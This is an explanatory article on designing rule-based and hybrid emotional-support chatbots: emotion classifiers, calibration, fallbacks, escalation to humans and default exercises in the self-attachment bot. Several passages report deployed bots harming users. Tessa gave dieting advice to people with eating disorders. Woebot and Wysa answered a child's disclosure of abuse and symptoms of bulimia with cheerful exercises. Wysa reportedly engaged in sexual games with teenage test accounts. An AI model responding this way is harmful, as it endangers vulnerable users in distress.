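# Emotional-support chatbots for anxious, scared or sad users: fallbacks, default exercises and human escalation

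## How a rule-based emotional-support chatbot works

An emotional-support chatbot is a program that converses by text with people who feel anxious, scared or sad. In a common design, the chatbot asks how the user feels, asks briefly about the reason, and then leads the user through a short self-help exercise. Such programs are available at any hour and cost little to run, and many people now use software for this kind of help. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (Golden and Aboujaoude, 2026) cites a nationally representative survey from late 2025 in which 19.2% of US adolescents and young adults had used an AI chatbot for mental health advice, and most of those users had told nobody.

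A rule-based chatbot follows a path that its developers fixed in advance. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a chatbot that uses decision trees, fixed options and keyword matching, and cannot produce its own content. A rule-based chatbot may contain a trained classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort text into categories, as long as rules decide what happens after the sorting. A chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on very large amounts of text, writes each reply afresh.

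Hybrid chatbots run an LLM within a set of rules. *Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot* (Pinna, Galletta and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of one such chatbot, Safespace, with students at a Swiss university. Classifiers estimate whether the user is opening up emotionally or wants advice, and the LLM adapts its replies accordingly. A second model checks the conversation for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. If it detects them, the LLM immediately stops replying, and the user sees an emergency message that the developers designed with university counsellors.

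### From ELIZA to the hybrids

The first chatbot, ELIZA, was rule-based. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote it at MIT in the early 1960s and described it in a 1966 paper. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he wanted a platform for research into human-machine conversation and did not intend to invent a chatbot. ELIZA's most famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly repeats clients' own words back to them.

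*Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016) describes a rule that looks for "you are" with anything before and after it, and answers "What makes you think I am", followed by whatever the user wrote after "are". A user who types "You are entitled to your opinion" gets the reply "What makes you think I am entitled to my opinion?" The program changes "your" to "my" without understanding the sentence. It is also extremely predictable. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports that Weizenbaum's recovered code, run with the 1966 script after some typing errors were corrected, followed the conversation printed in 1966 in all but two places.

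Woebot, Wysa and Tess are among the best-known rule-based services of the last decade. Woebot launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017. Its maker retired the app on 30 June 2025, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). Golden and Aboujaoude see the closure as a sign of regulatory uncertainty and a wider preference for generative systems.

Wysa still runs, but as a hybrid that its maker now describes as generative AI "in a deterministic framework". A randomised trial, *Real world testing of an artificial intelligence conversational* (2026), found that participants thought Wysa was easy to use, but that the limitations of its conversation hurt engagement. Depression scores changed about equally with and without Wysa, though the sample was too small to determine whether it affects them. An undated page on X2AI's website, *Affordable Mental Health Access With Proven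 Results*, still offers the company's chatbot Tess by text message, so the service is probably still running.

### What developers gain and lose by keeping to rules

A rule-based chatbot chooses only from replies that people can review and approve in advance, so it cannot generate an insult or invent medical advice. *An Empathetic AI Coach for Self-Attachment Therapy* (Alazraki, Ghachem and colleagues, 2021) cites a literature review which found that the large majority of mental health chatbots used no machine learning, because their makers preferred stable and predictable techniques. Mental health professionals often wrote the replies.

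The guarantee covers only a particular version of a bot, and a developer can easily lose it by changing the software, as happened with Tessa in 2022 and 2023. Tessa was a rule-based bot for the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), run by X2AI (also known as Cass), the company behind Tess. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped to lead the team that built Tessa, told NPR that the bot was designed so that it "couldn't go off the rails" (WYSU, 2023). The company later added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. Some testers received content about dieting and weight management that can harm people with eating disorders, and NEDA took the bot down. The company's chief executive said that NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive replied in the same story that nobody had told the charity about it and that it would not have approved (Michigan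 Public, 2023).

Purely rule-based bots are inflexible. They match keywords or patterns, so they miss whatever their designers did not foresee, and regular users soon see the same sentences again. Scripts also take a lot of work to write. In *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation*, Sun, de Wit and colleagues (2025) needed fifteen people with degrees in clinical or health psychology to write the dialogues for bots that encourage physical activity. They then had 43 people try a rule-based bot, an unguided LLM and two LLMs that followed the experts' scripts. The script-guided LLMs scored higher than the other two bots on empathy, relevance and adherence to therapeutic principles. Encouraging exercise is less sensitive than supporting someone in distress, so the result applies only partly to emotional support, but it suggests that scripts are worth keeping even when an LLM generates the replies.

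Du and colleagues pooled 15 chatbot studies from 2020 to 2025 and measured the difference between bot users and comparison groups in standard deviations, where 0.2 is considered small and 0.5 medium. Rule-based bots reduced depression by 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.51), but their effect on anxiety, 0.15, was indistinguishable from zero. LLM bots had higher average effects, 0.41 for depression and 0.71 for anxiety, but the evidence was so limited that both confidence intervals ran from well below zero to above 1.5. The review excluded people at risk of suicide, so it provides no evidence about the users for whom a mistake would matter most.

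### The SAT chatbot, step by step

One detailed example is a bot from Imperial College London that delivers the self-attachment technique (SAT), a therapy of 20 exercises, called protocols, that people do on their own. SAT is based on findings in developmental psychology that link a child's insecure bond with its carers to emotional disorders in adult life. Users imagine themselves as both the adult they are and the child they were, and the adult cares for the child as a good parent would. SAT aims to help the childhood self come to feel secure and give the adult ways to handle painful feelings.

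An earlier version of the bot ran on rules throughout. The version that Alazraki and colleagues tested keeps a fixed flowchart but adds trained models for two jobs: reading the user's first answer and choosing the wording of the bot's replies. Alazraki (2021), in *A deep-learning assisted empathetic guide for self-attachment therapy*, sets out the flow:

1. The bot asks for the user's first name and offers a choice of five characters, four with an age and sex and one, Kai, with neither.
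2. It asks "How are you feeling?" and the user answers in free text.
3. A classifier assigns the answer to sadness, anger, anxiety or fear, or happiness.
4. The bot checks its guess with the user. A user who disagrees picks the closest emotion from a list.
5. After a negative emotion, the bot asks about events that may have caused it, and then puts further questions in random order, for instance whether users always blame themselves when something goes wrong.
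6. The answers add exercises to a list. A "yes" to one of the further questions brings the list up on the screen, while a "no" brings another question.
7. The user chooses an exercise, does it, and reports back by selecting "I feel better" or "I feel worse".

Happy users follow a separate flow, in which the chatbot does not need to ask what caused their mood. All five characters follow the same flowchart and differ only in their wording.

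That wording is the cleverest part of the system, since it tries to cure the monotony of scripts without letting a model write freely. The developers paid 200 people online to rewrite 45 basic lines with more empathy, which yielded 2,143 versions. They cut these into single sentences and recombined sentences that came from the same basic line. For Kai, who draws on the whole collection, this produced 94,993 possible utterances. When the bot has to speak, it takes 15 candidates at random and gives each utterance *u* a score:

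R(u) = E(u) + 0.75 F(u) + 2 D(u)

E is empathy, as rated by a model trained on human ratings. F is fluency, which falls when the word sequence is improbable or repetitive. D is novelty, the lack of overlap with up to 50 of the bot's earlier utterances. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and the bot uses the utterance with the highest weighted total. Novelty has the largest weight.

The method loosens the guarantee a little. People reviewed every sentence, but nobody could review all of the nearly 95,000 combinations, and Alazraki and colleagues acknowledge that some contain repetitions or clashes of meaning. After looking through the results, they judged the quality satisfactory on average. The average may be the wrong measure for a user in distress, but a clumsy pairing of two harmless sentences is much less dangerous than freely generated text.

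### What the trial found

The team recruited 23 volunteers, aged 22 to 70, from outside any clinic, all of whom already knew SAT. Each agreed to four conversations with the bot over five days, two with Kai and two with other characters, and 16 returned the questionnaire. Of these, 75% agreed that Kai showed empathy and some of the rest agreed strongly. Only 20% had found the bot empathetic in the trial of the all-rules version. For engagement, 69% agreed or strongly agreed that Kai did well, compared with 30% in the earlier trial. For usefulness, the figures were 92% and 40%. The usefulness percentages fit 12 answers better than 16, so a few volunteers probably skipped that question. Sixty-three percent thought the bot was good at guessing their emotion.

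Two clinicians also tried it. Both found it useful and good at recognizing emotions, but they disagreed on whether it was empathetic and whether it was engaging.

These are the opinions of a few people who already liked the therapy, and the comparison is between two separate small trials. Nobody measured whether the volunteers' anxiety or sadness fell. The volunteers' complaints may be more informative than their scores. Some found the range of emotions too narrow and too extreme, since "slightly worried" became "anxious/scared". Several disliked having to say they felt better or worse after an exercise, when it might well have changed nothing.

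The developers acknowledged that the bot could give inappropriate responses where self-harm is involved, and that nobody had tested it on patients. The clinicians also asked for a way to recognise and handle messages about self-harm. This gap was tolerable for volunteers from the general population who knew the therapy, but it would be more serious in a public release.

### An LLM inside the flow

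The successor, described in *Structure Matters* (Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues, 2026), still follows a flow but uses an LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to converse with Farsi speakers. The conversation moves through 12 states, from the greeting through the user's emotion and its causes to the offer of an exercise, the exercise itself, feedback and goodbye. The LLM converses freely within each state but cannot choose to move to another. One prompt asks an LLM to judge whether the user has said enough to move on, and some states also require a minimum number of messages, such as two about the emotion. Another component sorts replies into "yes" and "no" to pick the next state. The system also writes a summary every three messages, which it uses as memory over the following days.

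The team wanted to know whether this structure was worth the trouble, and ran a randomised trial with 66 people over eight days. One group used the 12-state system. A second used a single LLM with the same SAT material and the same instructions, run together into one long prompt. The third got GPT-4o with no SAT content and almost no guidance. Participants did not know which version they had. Afterwards they rated it from 1 to 5, with these averages:

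| Rating | 12-state flow | One long prompt | Plain LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 3.96 | 3.04 | 3.21 |
| Trust | 3.14 | 2.74 | 2.74 |
| Empathy | 3.73 | 3.44 | 3.90 |
| Memory | 3.68 | 3.35 | 3.26 |
| Satisfaction | 3.64 | 3.35 | 3.47 |
| Off-topic replies (lower is better) | 1.73 | 2.30 | 2.00 |
| Ease of use | 4.00 | 3.83 | 3.79 |

Only the difference in naturalness was statistically reliable (p = 0.0018), and it remained so after correction for the number of ratings tested. This is slightly surprising, since a flowchart might be expected to make conversation more wooden. Message length may explain it. In the chat logs, the 12-state system's messages averaged 230 characters, against 409 for the long prompt and 635 for the plain LLM, so using it was more like a conversation and less like a lecture. The plain LLM scored higher on empathy, but that difference was not statistically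 reliable.

Elahimanesh and colleagues concede that they cannot tell how much of this is due to the states, because only the 12-state system had the long-term memory. Nearly all participants had a university degree. The trial measured no clinical outcome, so it does not show whether any version relieved distress.

### Where a fixed flow runs out

Rules work for situations their writers foresaw, but emotional support regularly produces three situations in which a flow like this has no good next step. One is when the user has a feeling the bot cannot identify. The 2021 bot chooses from four emotions, and a user who rejects its guess must still pick the closest item on a list.

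A user may also refuse the exercise, which the whole conversation leads up to. In the 2026 flow, a user who says "no" to the first offer goes straight to the closing phase, so someone who arrived upset may leave with only a few encouraging words.

The last and most serious state is a crisis, in which the user may soon come to serious harm through suicide, self-harm, abuse or a medical emergency. None of the 12 states in the 2026 design is for a crisis. The 2021 bot asks some users whether they are going through a "personal crisis", but the term refers to trouble with loved ones, such as falling out with friends. Answering "yes" adds two exercises to the list.

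## Recognising how the user feels, and what to do when the bot cannot

The SAT chatbot asks users "How are you feeling?" The answer determines whether they follow the happy or the unhappy branch of the flowchart and affects how the bot words its replies. The bot therefore needs an emotion classifier, and the SAT developers have published test results for several since 2021.

### From keywords to a language model

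The all-rules version of the bot identified emotions by looking for keywords. As Alazraki describes it, the program had two lists for each of four emotions, one of words that counted for the emotion and one of words that counted against it. The developers extended both lists with synonyms from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. For each emotion, the program added a point for every "for" word in the message and subtracted one for every "against" word, then chose the emotion with the most points. It broke ties by choosing the emotion that came first in this order: happiness, sadness, anger, then anxiety or fear.

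A message with none of the listed words scores zero on all four emotions, and the tie rule then classifies it as happy. A user who writes "like I'm made of stone" would probably end up on the happy branch, where the bot does not ask what is wrong.

The 2021 version replaced the keywords with RoBERTa, a language model that developers can train to sort text. The team trained it first on Twitter posts labelled by emotion, then on sentences from its own surveys. On the same test, the keywords got 63.03% of sentences right and RoBERTa got 94.96%, which is consistent with a test of 119 sentences (75 and 113 correct). With so few sentences, RoBERTa's true accuracy on similar text could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%, but the improvement is too large to be luck.

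### Why users were less impressed

In the trial, only 10 of the 16 users agreed that the bot was good at guessing their emotion. Four neither agreed nor disagreed, and two disagreed.

Some of the gap arises because the test measures accuracy per sentence, while users answering the questionnaire looked back on about four conversations. If a bot guesses correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, about one user in five will see at least one mistake in four guesses.

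The test was also easier than real use. Alazraki and colleagues paid people online to answer "How are you feeling?" as if they felt a particular emotion. Someone told to sound sad is likely to say so plainly, and the researchers acknowledge that training on imitated feelings may hurt performance in real situations. Upset people typing on a phone will often write less clearly than these participants, who all had English as their first language and at least a college education. The team also rejected badly written responses and corrected small mistakes in the rest.

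The bot also has no categories for loneliness, shame or numbness, and it ignores how strong an emotion is, which is why it labelled "slightly worried" as "anxious/scared". An accuracy test would count that label as correct, since worry belongs with anxiety, but the volunteers who complained about it did not feel understood. The classifier returns exactly one emotion, although people can be sad and angry at once. The developers suggest a multi-label classifier, which would make a separate yes-or-no judgement for each emotion and could therefore return two emotions or none.

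### Other languages, more emotions

Two later versions of the bot help show how far to trust a test score. Law, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *A Multilingual Virtual Guide for Self-Attachment Technique*, built a Mandarin version largely by machine-translating the English sentences and correcting the results by hand. Their main classifier got 93.86% of the translated test sentences right, but only 90.00% of 120 sentences composed in Mandarin. They then trained a smaller model to imitate the main one, because it could answer about six times as fast. The smaller model scored 91.22% on translated text but 80.83% on native text, so a developer who tested it only on translations would not have seen that it misread almost one native sentence in five.

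*From Words and Exercises to Wellness* (Elahimanesh, Salehi and colleagues, 2023) addresses the narrow range of emotions with a Farsi chatbot that distinguishes 12, including shame, guilt, envy, jealousy, disappointment and insecurity. This chatbot came before the LLM version with 12 states. The team generated some of the 6,168 training sentences with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI LLM, and added the rest by hand. Overall accuracy was 92.13%, which is impressive with three times as many categories.

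The classifier did worse than its average on the emotions that matter most here. When it chose "anxious", it was right only 71.78% of the time, and for "sad" the figure was 79.68%. It also missed a quarter of the sentences that expressed insecurity. It was almost perfect on envy and jealousy, which people often confuse. The most likely explanation is that many of the training and test sentences named their emotion more plainly than real users do. The 51 volunteers gave the bot an average of 6.78 out of 10 for interpreting their emotions, the lowest of the eight scores on the questionnaire.

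| Classifier | Emotions | Accuracy in tests | Users' opinion of its guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, keywords | 4 | 63% | Not asked |
| English, RoBERTa | 4 | 95% | 63% agreed they were good |
| Mandarin and English, smaller model | 4 | 91% on translated Mandarin, 81% on native Mandarin, 85% on English | 93% agreed for Mandarin, 89% for English |
| Farsi | 12 | 92% | 6.78 out of 10 |

The smaller bilingual model did worse than RoBERTa on English sentences but much better with users. The cause is unclear because the trials involved different people, most of the bilingual volunteers were new to SAT, and Law and colleagues had also changed how the bot responds after an exercise. Developers should not assume that a few more points of accuracy will make users feel better understood, and they may gain more from handling wrong guesses well.

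### When to ask and when to guess

The 2021 bot asks the user to confirm every guess. Alazraki presents this step as a way to avoid misclassification altogether, but it means that even users whose messages were clear must answer another question. The alternative is to ask only when the classifier is unsure, and simple arithmetic shows how unsure it must be for asking to be worthwhile.

Suppose that a wrong guess costs W and a question costs A, in whatever unit the designer likes, and that the classifier gives its top emotion a probability of *p*. A correct guess costs nothing. Acting on the guess then costs (1 − p)W on average, while asking costs A. Asking is cheaper when

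A < (1 − p)W, or equivalently p < 1 − A/W

The bot asks the user instead of acting on its guess when the probability that the guess is right falls below 1 − A/W, the confidence threshold. Engineers call this Chow's reject rule, after C. K. Chow, who worked it out for machines that read printed characters.

If a wrong guess is ten times as bad as a question (W = 10, A = 1), the threshold is 0.90. If it is three times as bad (W = 3, A = 1), the threshold is 0.67. Suppose the bot's guess has a 0.80 probability of being right. In the first case the bot should ask, because guessing carries an average penalty of 2 and asking carries a penalty of 1. In the second case the average penalty for guessing is only 0.6, so the bot should guess.

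Both cases can arise within one bot. In the SAT flowchart, all negative emotions share the same structure, so a bot that mistakes a user's sadness for anxiety will only use slightly inappropriate wording. If it mistakes the sadness for happiness, it will take the user through the wrong conversation. A sensible designer would give the second mistake a much higher W, so that the bot must be more certain before it takes the happy branch.

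The savings can be large. Imagine 100 messages whose probabilities are accurate: 70 with a top probability of 0.97, 20 with 0.80 and 10 with 0.50. The expected total costs, with A = 1, are:

| Policy | W = 10 | W = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess | 111 | 33.3 |
| Always ask | 100 | 100 |
| Ask below the threshold | 51 | 28.3 |

Confirming every guess can still be the right choice if each question bothers the user very little. If confirming takes one tap on "yes" and users barely notice it, A might be 0.1. With W = 10, the threshold then rises to 0.99, and the bot should ask about all 100 messages. The SAT bot's confirmation step is therefore defensible as long as it stays quick.

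The formula also assumes that the user's answer will make the emotion clear, but often it won't. Let *s* be the chance that it does, and suppose that the bot otherwise acts on its original guess. The expected loss from asking is then A + (1 − s)(1 − p)W, and the threshold becomes 1 − A/(sW). With W = 10, A = 1 and s = 0.5, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.80, so asking is worthwhile less often.

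### The stated probability has to be honest

All of this fails if the classifier's probabilities are wrong. A classifier is calibrated if, among all the messages to which it gives a probability of 0.9, it is right about 90% of the time. An accurate classifier can still be poorly calibrated. Neural networks are often overconfident. If one gives a probability of 0.95 to guesses that are right only 80% of the time, those guesses will pass a threshold of 0.90, and each will carry an average penalty of 2, compared with 1 for asking a question.

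Developers can check calibration by collecting messages with known emotions, grouping them by the classifier's stated probability, and counting how many it got right in each group. A common repair is temperature scaling. The classifier first computes a raw score *z* for each emotion and then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher T makes the probabilities less extreme without changing which emotion comes first. For example, raw scores of 4, 1, 0 and 0 give the top emotion a probability of 0.92 when T is 1, but only 0.67 when T is 2. With a threshold of 0.90, the bot would act on the emotion in the first case and ask the user in the second. Developers choose the T that makes the probabilities fit the results best.

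The messages for this check must resemble those of real users. If developers calibrate a classifier on imitated feelings or translated sentences, it may be overconfident when real users write to it. The smaller Mandarin model was ten percentage points less accurate on native text than on translated text, and nothing in its design would lower its stated probabilities by the same amount.

### Messages that fit no category

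Calibration on sad, angry, anxious and happy sentences does not help with a message that expresses none of these emotions. The conversion formula makes the probabilities add up to 1, so a high value for sadness means only that sadness fits much better than the other three. The result depends only on the differences between the scores, not on their overall level. Raw scores of −4, −7, −8 and −8, all low, produce the same probabilities as 4, 1, 0 and 0, including 0.92 for the top emotion. A message about a lost password, a reply in another language or a row of random letters can therefore receive a confident label.

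Software that looks for the nearest stored text has the same difficulty, because some text will always be nearest, even to an unrelated message. The Farsi bot includes a module that answers questions about SAT by finding the most similar question in a collection of 140 question-and-answer pairs. It found the right answer for 80.12% of test queries, but Elahimanesh and colleagues made those queries by rewording questions from the collection, so every query had a right answer there.

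Developers can set a minimum similarity for a match, train an extra category on messages that fit no other category, or use a multi-label classifier, which can give every emotion a low probability. Each helps, though the extra category only covers the kinds of messages in its training data. LLMs do not remove the problem, because they can misread a message and still reply fluently.

A no match occurs when the bot detects that it cannot assign a message to any state or request it has a rule for. This is less dangerous than a confident mistake, because the bot can at least respond to the failure. Some of these messages, though they may look like noise, are the most serious a bot will ever receive.

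### The BBC's test of Woebot and Wysa

In 2018, both apps ran mainly on scripts and had ratings that made them available to children. The BBC's *Child advice chatbots fail to spot sexual abuse* describes a test that year in which someone wrote to them as a 12-year-old who was being forced to have sex. Neither app told the apparent victim to seek emergency help.

Woebot said it was sorry, but added that the message showed "how much you care about connection and that's really kind of beautiful". When the tester mentioned being scared, Woebot suggested rewriting the negative thought to be more balanced. When the tester sent a second version of the message, about being worried about pressure, Woebot talked about a magic dial for adjusting anxiety. Wysa told the child "You seem to be doing well overall", suggested a psychologist and showed a cartoon whale with the words "keep swimming".

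Judging by their replies, the bots seem to have picked out something they recognised, such as fear, worry or a relationship, and responded to that. In Woebot's case, recognising the emotion made matters worse, because it correctly labelled the child's feelings as fear but then offered an exercise for people whose fears are exaggerated. A bot that said it did not understand would have done less harm.

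Both apps flagged messages that suggested self-harm and directed users to emergency services and helplines. Their developers had foreseen self-harm and written rules for it, but had not prepared well enough for abuse, eating disorders or illegal drugs. When the tester described symptoms of bulimia, Wysa asked what they were looking forward to that day. The tester named the symptom again, and Wysa replied that it was nice to learn what made them happy. It had apparently accepted any reply as an answer to its question.

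Woebot's maker updated the software to recognise the BBC's phrases, added a check that users were at least 18, and said that nobody should use the app in a crisis. Its chief executive, Alison Darcy, agreed that conversational AI was "not capable of adequately detecting crisis situations among children". Touchkin, which made Wysa, said that the app could already handle some situations involving coerced sex, and promised to improve how it handled others. The company continued to offer the app to teenagers from the age of 13.

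The age limit was probably the most useful of these changes. Adding the phrases from a journalist's test improves the bot's handling of those phrases only, and other children will use different ones.

Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps*, a risk assessment from May 2026, reports that Wysa played adult sexual games with test accounts for 13-year-olds and celebrated behaviour typical of eating disorders. Common Sense Media rated Wysa's overall risk "Unacceptable", and that of two other services for teenagers, Alongside and Sonar, "Low" and "Minimal". Because Wysa became a hybrid between 2018 and 2026, its failures in those years may have different technical causes.

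### How people want a bot to repair a misunderstanding

A fallback is what the bot says or does after a no match. The most useful comparison of fallbacks, *Resilient Chatbots* (Ashktorab, Jain and colleagues, 2019), comes from customer service. Participants saw pairs of scripted conversations about shopping, banking or travel, in which a bot misunderstood a request and tried to recover. In the banking version, a customer wants to add a daughter to a credit card and the bot takes this as a request to add a new card. Participants chose the bot they preferred and explained why. After excluding the 40% who failed attention checks, the researchers had 1,624 choices from 203 people.

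They compared eight strategies:

- acting on the best guess without mentioning any doubt;
- saying that it did not understand and repeating the opening question;
- asking the user to confirm the best guess;
- offering a list of likely meanings;
- passing the user to a human;
- highlighting the words in the message that led to the guess;
- naming those words in a question that asks for confirmation;
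- pointing out the words that the bot did not know.

The list of options beat each of the other seven by a statistically significant margin. Participants found it quick, and it saved them typing. Several liked being able to choose "none of the above" when the bot had misunderstood them. Pointing out the words the bot didn't know came second. Many people found it rude when the bot silently acted on its best guess, although they tolerated this better when the next attempt succeeded.

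People ranked passing the case to a human last when the bot understood the customer's second attempt, because they considered the handover unnecessary. When the second attempt also failed, they ranked the handover second.

The participants read these conversations instead of having them, and none of them was upset. Customers who want a credit card also know what they are asking for, whereas people in distress may not know what they feel. Participants who enjoyed chatting with bots liked the silent best guess more than others did and tended to like lists less, though the second difference was marginal. People who turn to a bot for emotional support may well be similar, which suggests particular caution. However, lists have done well elsewhere. *Troubleshooting Conversations* (2024), an experiment that compared requests to rephrase, suggestions of what the user might mean, and politeness, also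 found a benefit from suggestions.

*Oh, Sorry, I Think I Interrupted You* (2024) studied a setting closer to emotional support, a robot that coached people in well-being. It asked users how the robot should respond in 12 situations where it had made a mistake, such as misunderstanding them or asking generic questions. Users could choose several responses for each situation. They chose a brief apology most often (48 times), followed by doing nothing (32), an empathic response (15), instructions for the user (10) and a technical explanation (6). One user wanted an empathic apology but did not necessarily want to be asked how the mistake had felt.

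Doing nothing was popular in the coaching study, but people in the customer-service study disliked bots that ignored a possible mistake. The consequences of the mistake may explain the difference. A generic question from a coach does little harm and a long apology interrupts the conversation, while a bank that carries out the wrong request creates work for the customer. The coaching study did not include offering a list among the five responses it counted, so its results are more useful for wording a bot's apology than for deciding what should follow it.

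### The fallback, step by step

These findings and the arithmetic above support a sequence like the one below. A separate check for signs of a crisis must run on the user's message before the sequence begins, and on each further reply.

1. **Admit it.** The bot says briefly that it did not understand: "Sorry, I didn't get that." It takes the blame and does not comment on the user's spelling or choice of words.
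2. **Ask once for other words.** "Could you tell me in another way how you're feeling?" The question should differ from the first one, since repeating it word for word gives the user nothing new to work with.
3. **Offer a list.** It might contain "a bit worried", "very anxious or scared", "sad", "angry", "several of these" and "fine", and it must contain "none of these" and "I don't know".
4. **Go on without a label.** The bot stops trying to name the feeling, uses neutral wording and moves towards a default exercise, one that it can offer when nothing the user has said or chosen selects another.
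5. **Offer a person.** The bot tells users how to reach a human, whether or not they want to go on with the exercise.

Since people preferred a list to being asked again, a bot that can show buttons and a text box together should probably merge the second and third steps. Buttons are easier for the bot to handle, but it should keep the text box, because a child in the situation the BBC imagined would find no button for it and would have no other way to tell the bot.

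"None of these" and "I don't know" call for different replies. Users who choose "none of these" probably have a feeling in mind, so the bot can invite them to type their own word for it. It should be careful about repeating that word in a ready-made sentence, as ELIZA did, because it still does not understand what the word means. If users choose "I don't know", the bot should accept the answer and move on, because many people struggle to name their feelings and further questions can make a request for comfort feel like a test.

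Continuing without a specific emotion label does less harm than it seems to, because the SAT flowchart depends mostly on whether the emotion is positive or negative. A bot that cannot distinguish sadness from anxiety can just ask whether the user feels good or bad. If the user cannot answer, the branch for negative emotions is the safer choice. A happy user there has to answer an unnecessary question or two, while an unhappy user on the happy branch misses the part of the conversation meant for them. The developers would have to write a neutral version of each reply, because the existing ones assume a particular emotion.

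### How many failures are enough

Two failures in a row are a reasonable limit, although the research does not include a tested number. The customer-service study suggests this limit because people in it began to favour a human after the second misunderstanding.

The extended threshold formula supports the same conclusion. Each further question is likely to annoy the user more and help less. Suppose a wrong guess still does 10 units of harm. The first question does 1 unit and works 80% of the time, the second does 2 and works half the time, and the third does 3 and works a quarter of the time. The thresholds, 1 − A/(sW), are then 0.875, 0.60 and −0.20. If the bot's best guess has a probability of 0.50, the first two questions are worth asking because 0.50 is below their thresholds. The third is never worth asking, because a probability cannot be negative. These numbers are invented, and a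 designer with real data should replace them, but if questions keep becoming more annoying and less effective, the bot should eventually stop asking.

A bot should also count its misunderstandings across the whole conversation. A user who is misunderstood at the greeting, when describing the cause and after the exercise has had a poor experience, even if no two failures came in a row. Offering a human after the third failure would be sensible. Users who ask for a human should get the offer immediately, whatever the count.

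### What deployed bots disclose

JEM, a rule-based chatbot about body image and eating disorders, ran on the websites of Monash University in Australia and the National Eating Disorder Information Centre in Canada. Users could choose from menus or type freely. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) reports that when JEM could not match a user's message, its fallback was to reply "I'm just a simple bot so I'm still learning how to respond" and point the user to its buttons. It also gave contacts for crisis services every time.

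This message admits the failure, offers options and mentions people who can help. Including the contacts every time is wise, since JEM's separate detector for phrases about suicide and self-harm is bound to miss some, and no human monitored the conversations. However, a user who makes a typing error gets the same reply as one who discloses abuse. The message also does not invite users to rephrase, though they can still type in the text box.

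Sharp and colleagues give no no-match rate, so how often users saw this reply is unknown. They count 6,862 sessions and 39,184 interactions in the first six months in Australia, and 1,332 sessions and 5,370 interactions in Canada. If only 5% of the Australian interactions had ended in a no match, users would have seen the reply almost 2,000 times. The nearest substitute is a survey in which about 92% of respondents in each country said they had found the information they wanted. Only 230 people completed it, and users who gave up after the bot failed to understand them were probably the least likely to complete it.

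The SAT papers measure how often their classifiers are right on prepared sentences, which also doesn't show how often live conversations break down. Privacy is one obstacle to measuring this. At the end of each session, the 2021 SAT bot permanently deletes what the user typed, which protects the user but prevents the developers from reading the messages the bot misunderstood. A bot could still count its no-matches, note the step at which each occurred, and record whether the user carried on or left, without storing any messages.

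## Choosing an exercise when the user turns down every suggestion

After a bot identifies a user's emotion, or stops trying to, it must choose an exercise to suggest. The 2021 SAT bot does this with a short set of rules, which Alazraki published. The rules produce a default exercise almost by accident.

### Seven questions in random order

After asking what caused a negative emotion, the bot asks one of seven other questions at random. If the user answers "yes", the bot adds particular exercises to the list of suggestions and stops asking questions. If the user answers "no", it adds Protocol 13 to the list and asks another question.

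| The bot asks whether the user | "Yes" adds protocols | "No" adds protocol |
|---|---|---|
| has felt envy, hatred, mistrust or something similar towards someone | 13, 14 | 13 |
| believes they should be someone else's saviour | 8, 15, 16, 19 | 13 |
| feels like a victim and blames someone else for it | 8, 15, 16, 19 | 13 |
| is trying to control someone | 8, 15, 16, 19 | 13 |
| always blames themselves when something goes wrong | 8, 15, 16, 19 | 13 |
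| may have ignored other viewpoints in earlier conversations | 13, 19 | 13 |
| is in a personal crisis, such as falling out with friends | 13, 17 | 13 |

In Protocol 8, users relax their face and body. They examine their habits of acting as persecutor, victim or rescuer in Protocol 15, and the habits they formed with their parents in Protocol 16. In Protocol 19, they argue both sides of a belief they hold. Protocol 14 is for restraining the childhood self's antisocial impulses, and Protocol 17 is for working through a crisis with friends or family.

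Alazraki randomised the order of the questions to keep conversations varied, but the order also changes the advice. If a user would truthfully answer "yes" to both self-blame and a personal crisis, the questioning stops at whichever comes first, so half the time this user doesn't get Protocol 17, the exercise for personal crises.

The order also affects how many questions the bot asks. If *k* of the seven questions apply to a user (*k* ≥ 1), the bot asks 8/(*k* + 1) questions on average, which is four if one applies and fewer than three if two do. If none apply, the user has to answer all seven.

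### A user who says "no" throughout

The bot asks seven fairly personal questions at this stage and adds Protocol 13 to the list after each "no". Because it removes duplicates, every user who answers "no" to all seven ends the stage with only that exercise on the list.

Protocol 13 uses the familiar picture that can be seen as either a black vase or two white faces. The vase stands for the user's negative emotional patterns, and the faces stand for the adult and childhood selves, now connected. Users try to switch from seeing the vase to seeing the faces, and laugh victoriously when they succeed.

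Alazraki gives no reason for choosing Protocol 13, and took most of the recommendation rules from Ali Ghachem's earlier version of the bot. One possible reason is that the exercise is aimed at negative emotions in general and does not ask users to relive a painful event, so it may suit someone whose trouble the bot has failed to identify. But the rules also add it after three of the seven "yes" answers, so it looks more like a general-purpose suggestion than a deliberate choice for people whom nothing else fits. One volunteer in the trial named it as a favourite.

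This user will usually see more than one exercise, because the list has two other sources. One is the earlier set of questions about causes. Alazraki includes a sample conversation with a user worried about paying next month's rent. The user says that the cause is recent and that Protocol 11, in which the adult self comforts the childhood self over a current feeling, has not stirred up difficult emotions. The user then answers "no" to four of the seven questions and "yes" to the one about self-blame. According to the table, the list should now hold Protocols 8, 13, 15, 16 and 19, yet the user picks Protocol 11. It almost certainly came from the earlier question about recent events. Protocol 6, a similar exercise for painful childhood memories, is presumably added the same way when the cause is distant.

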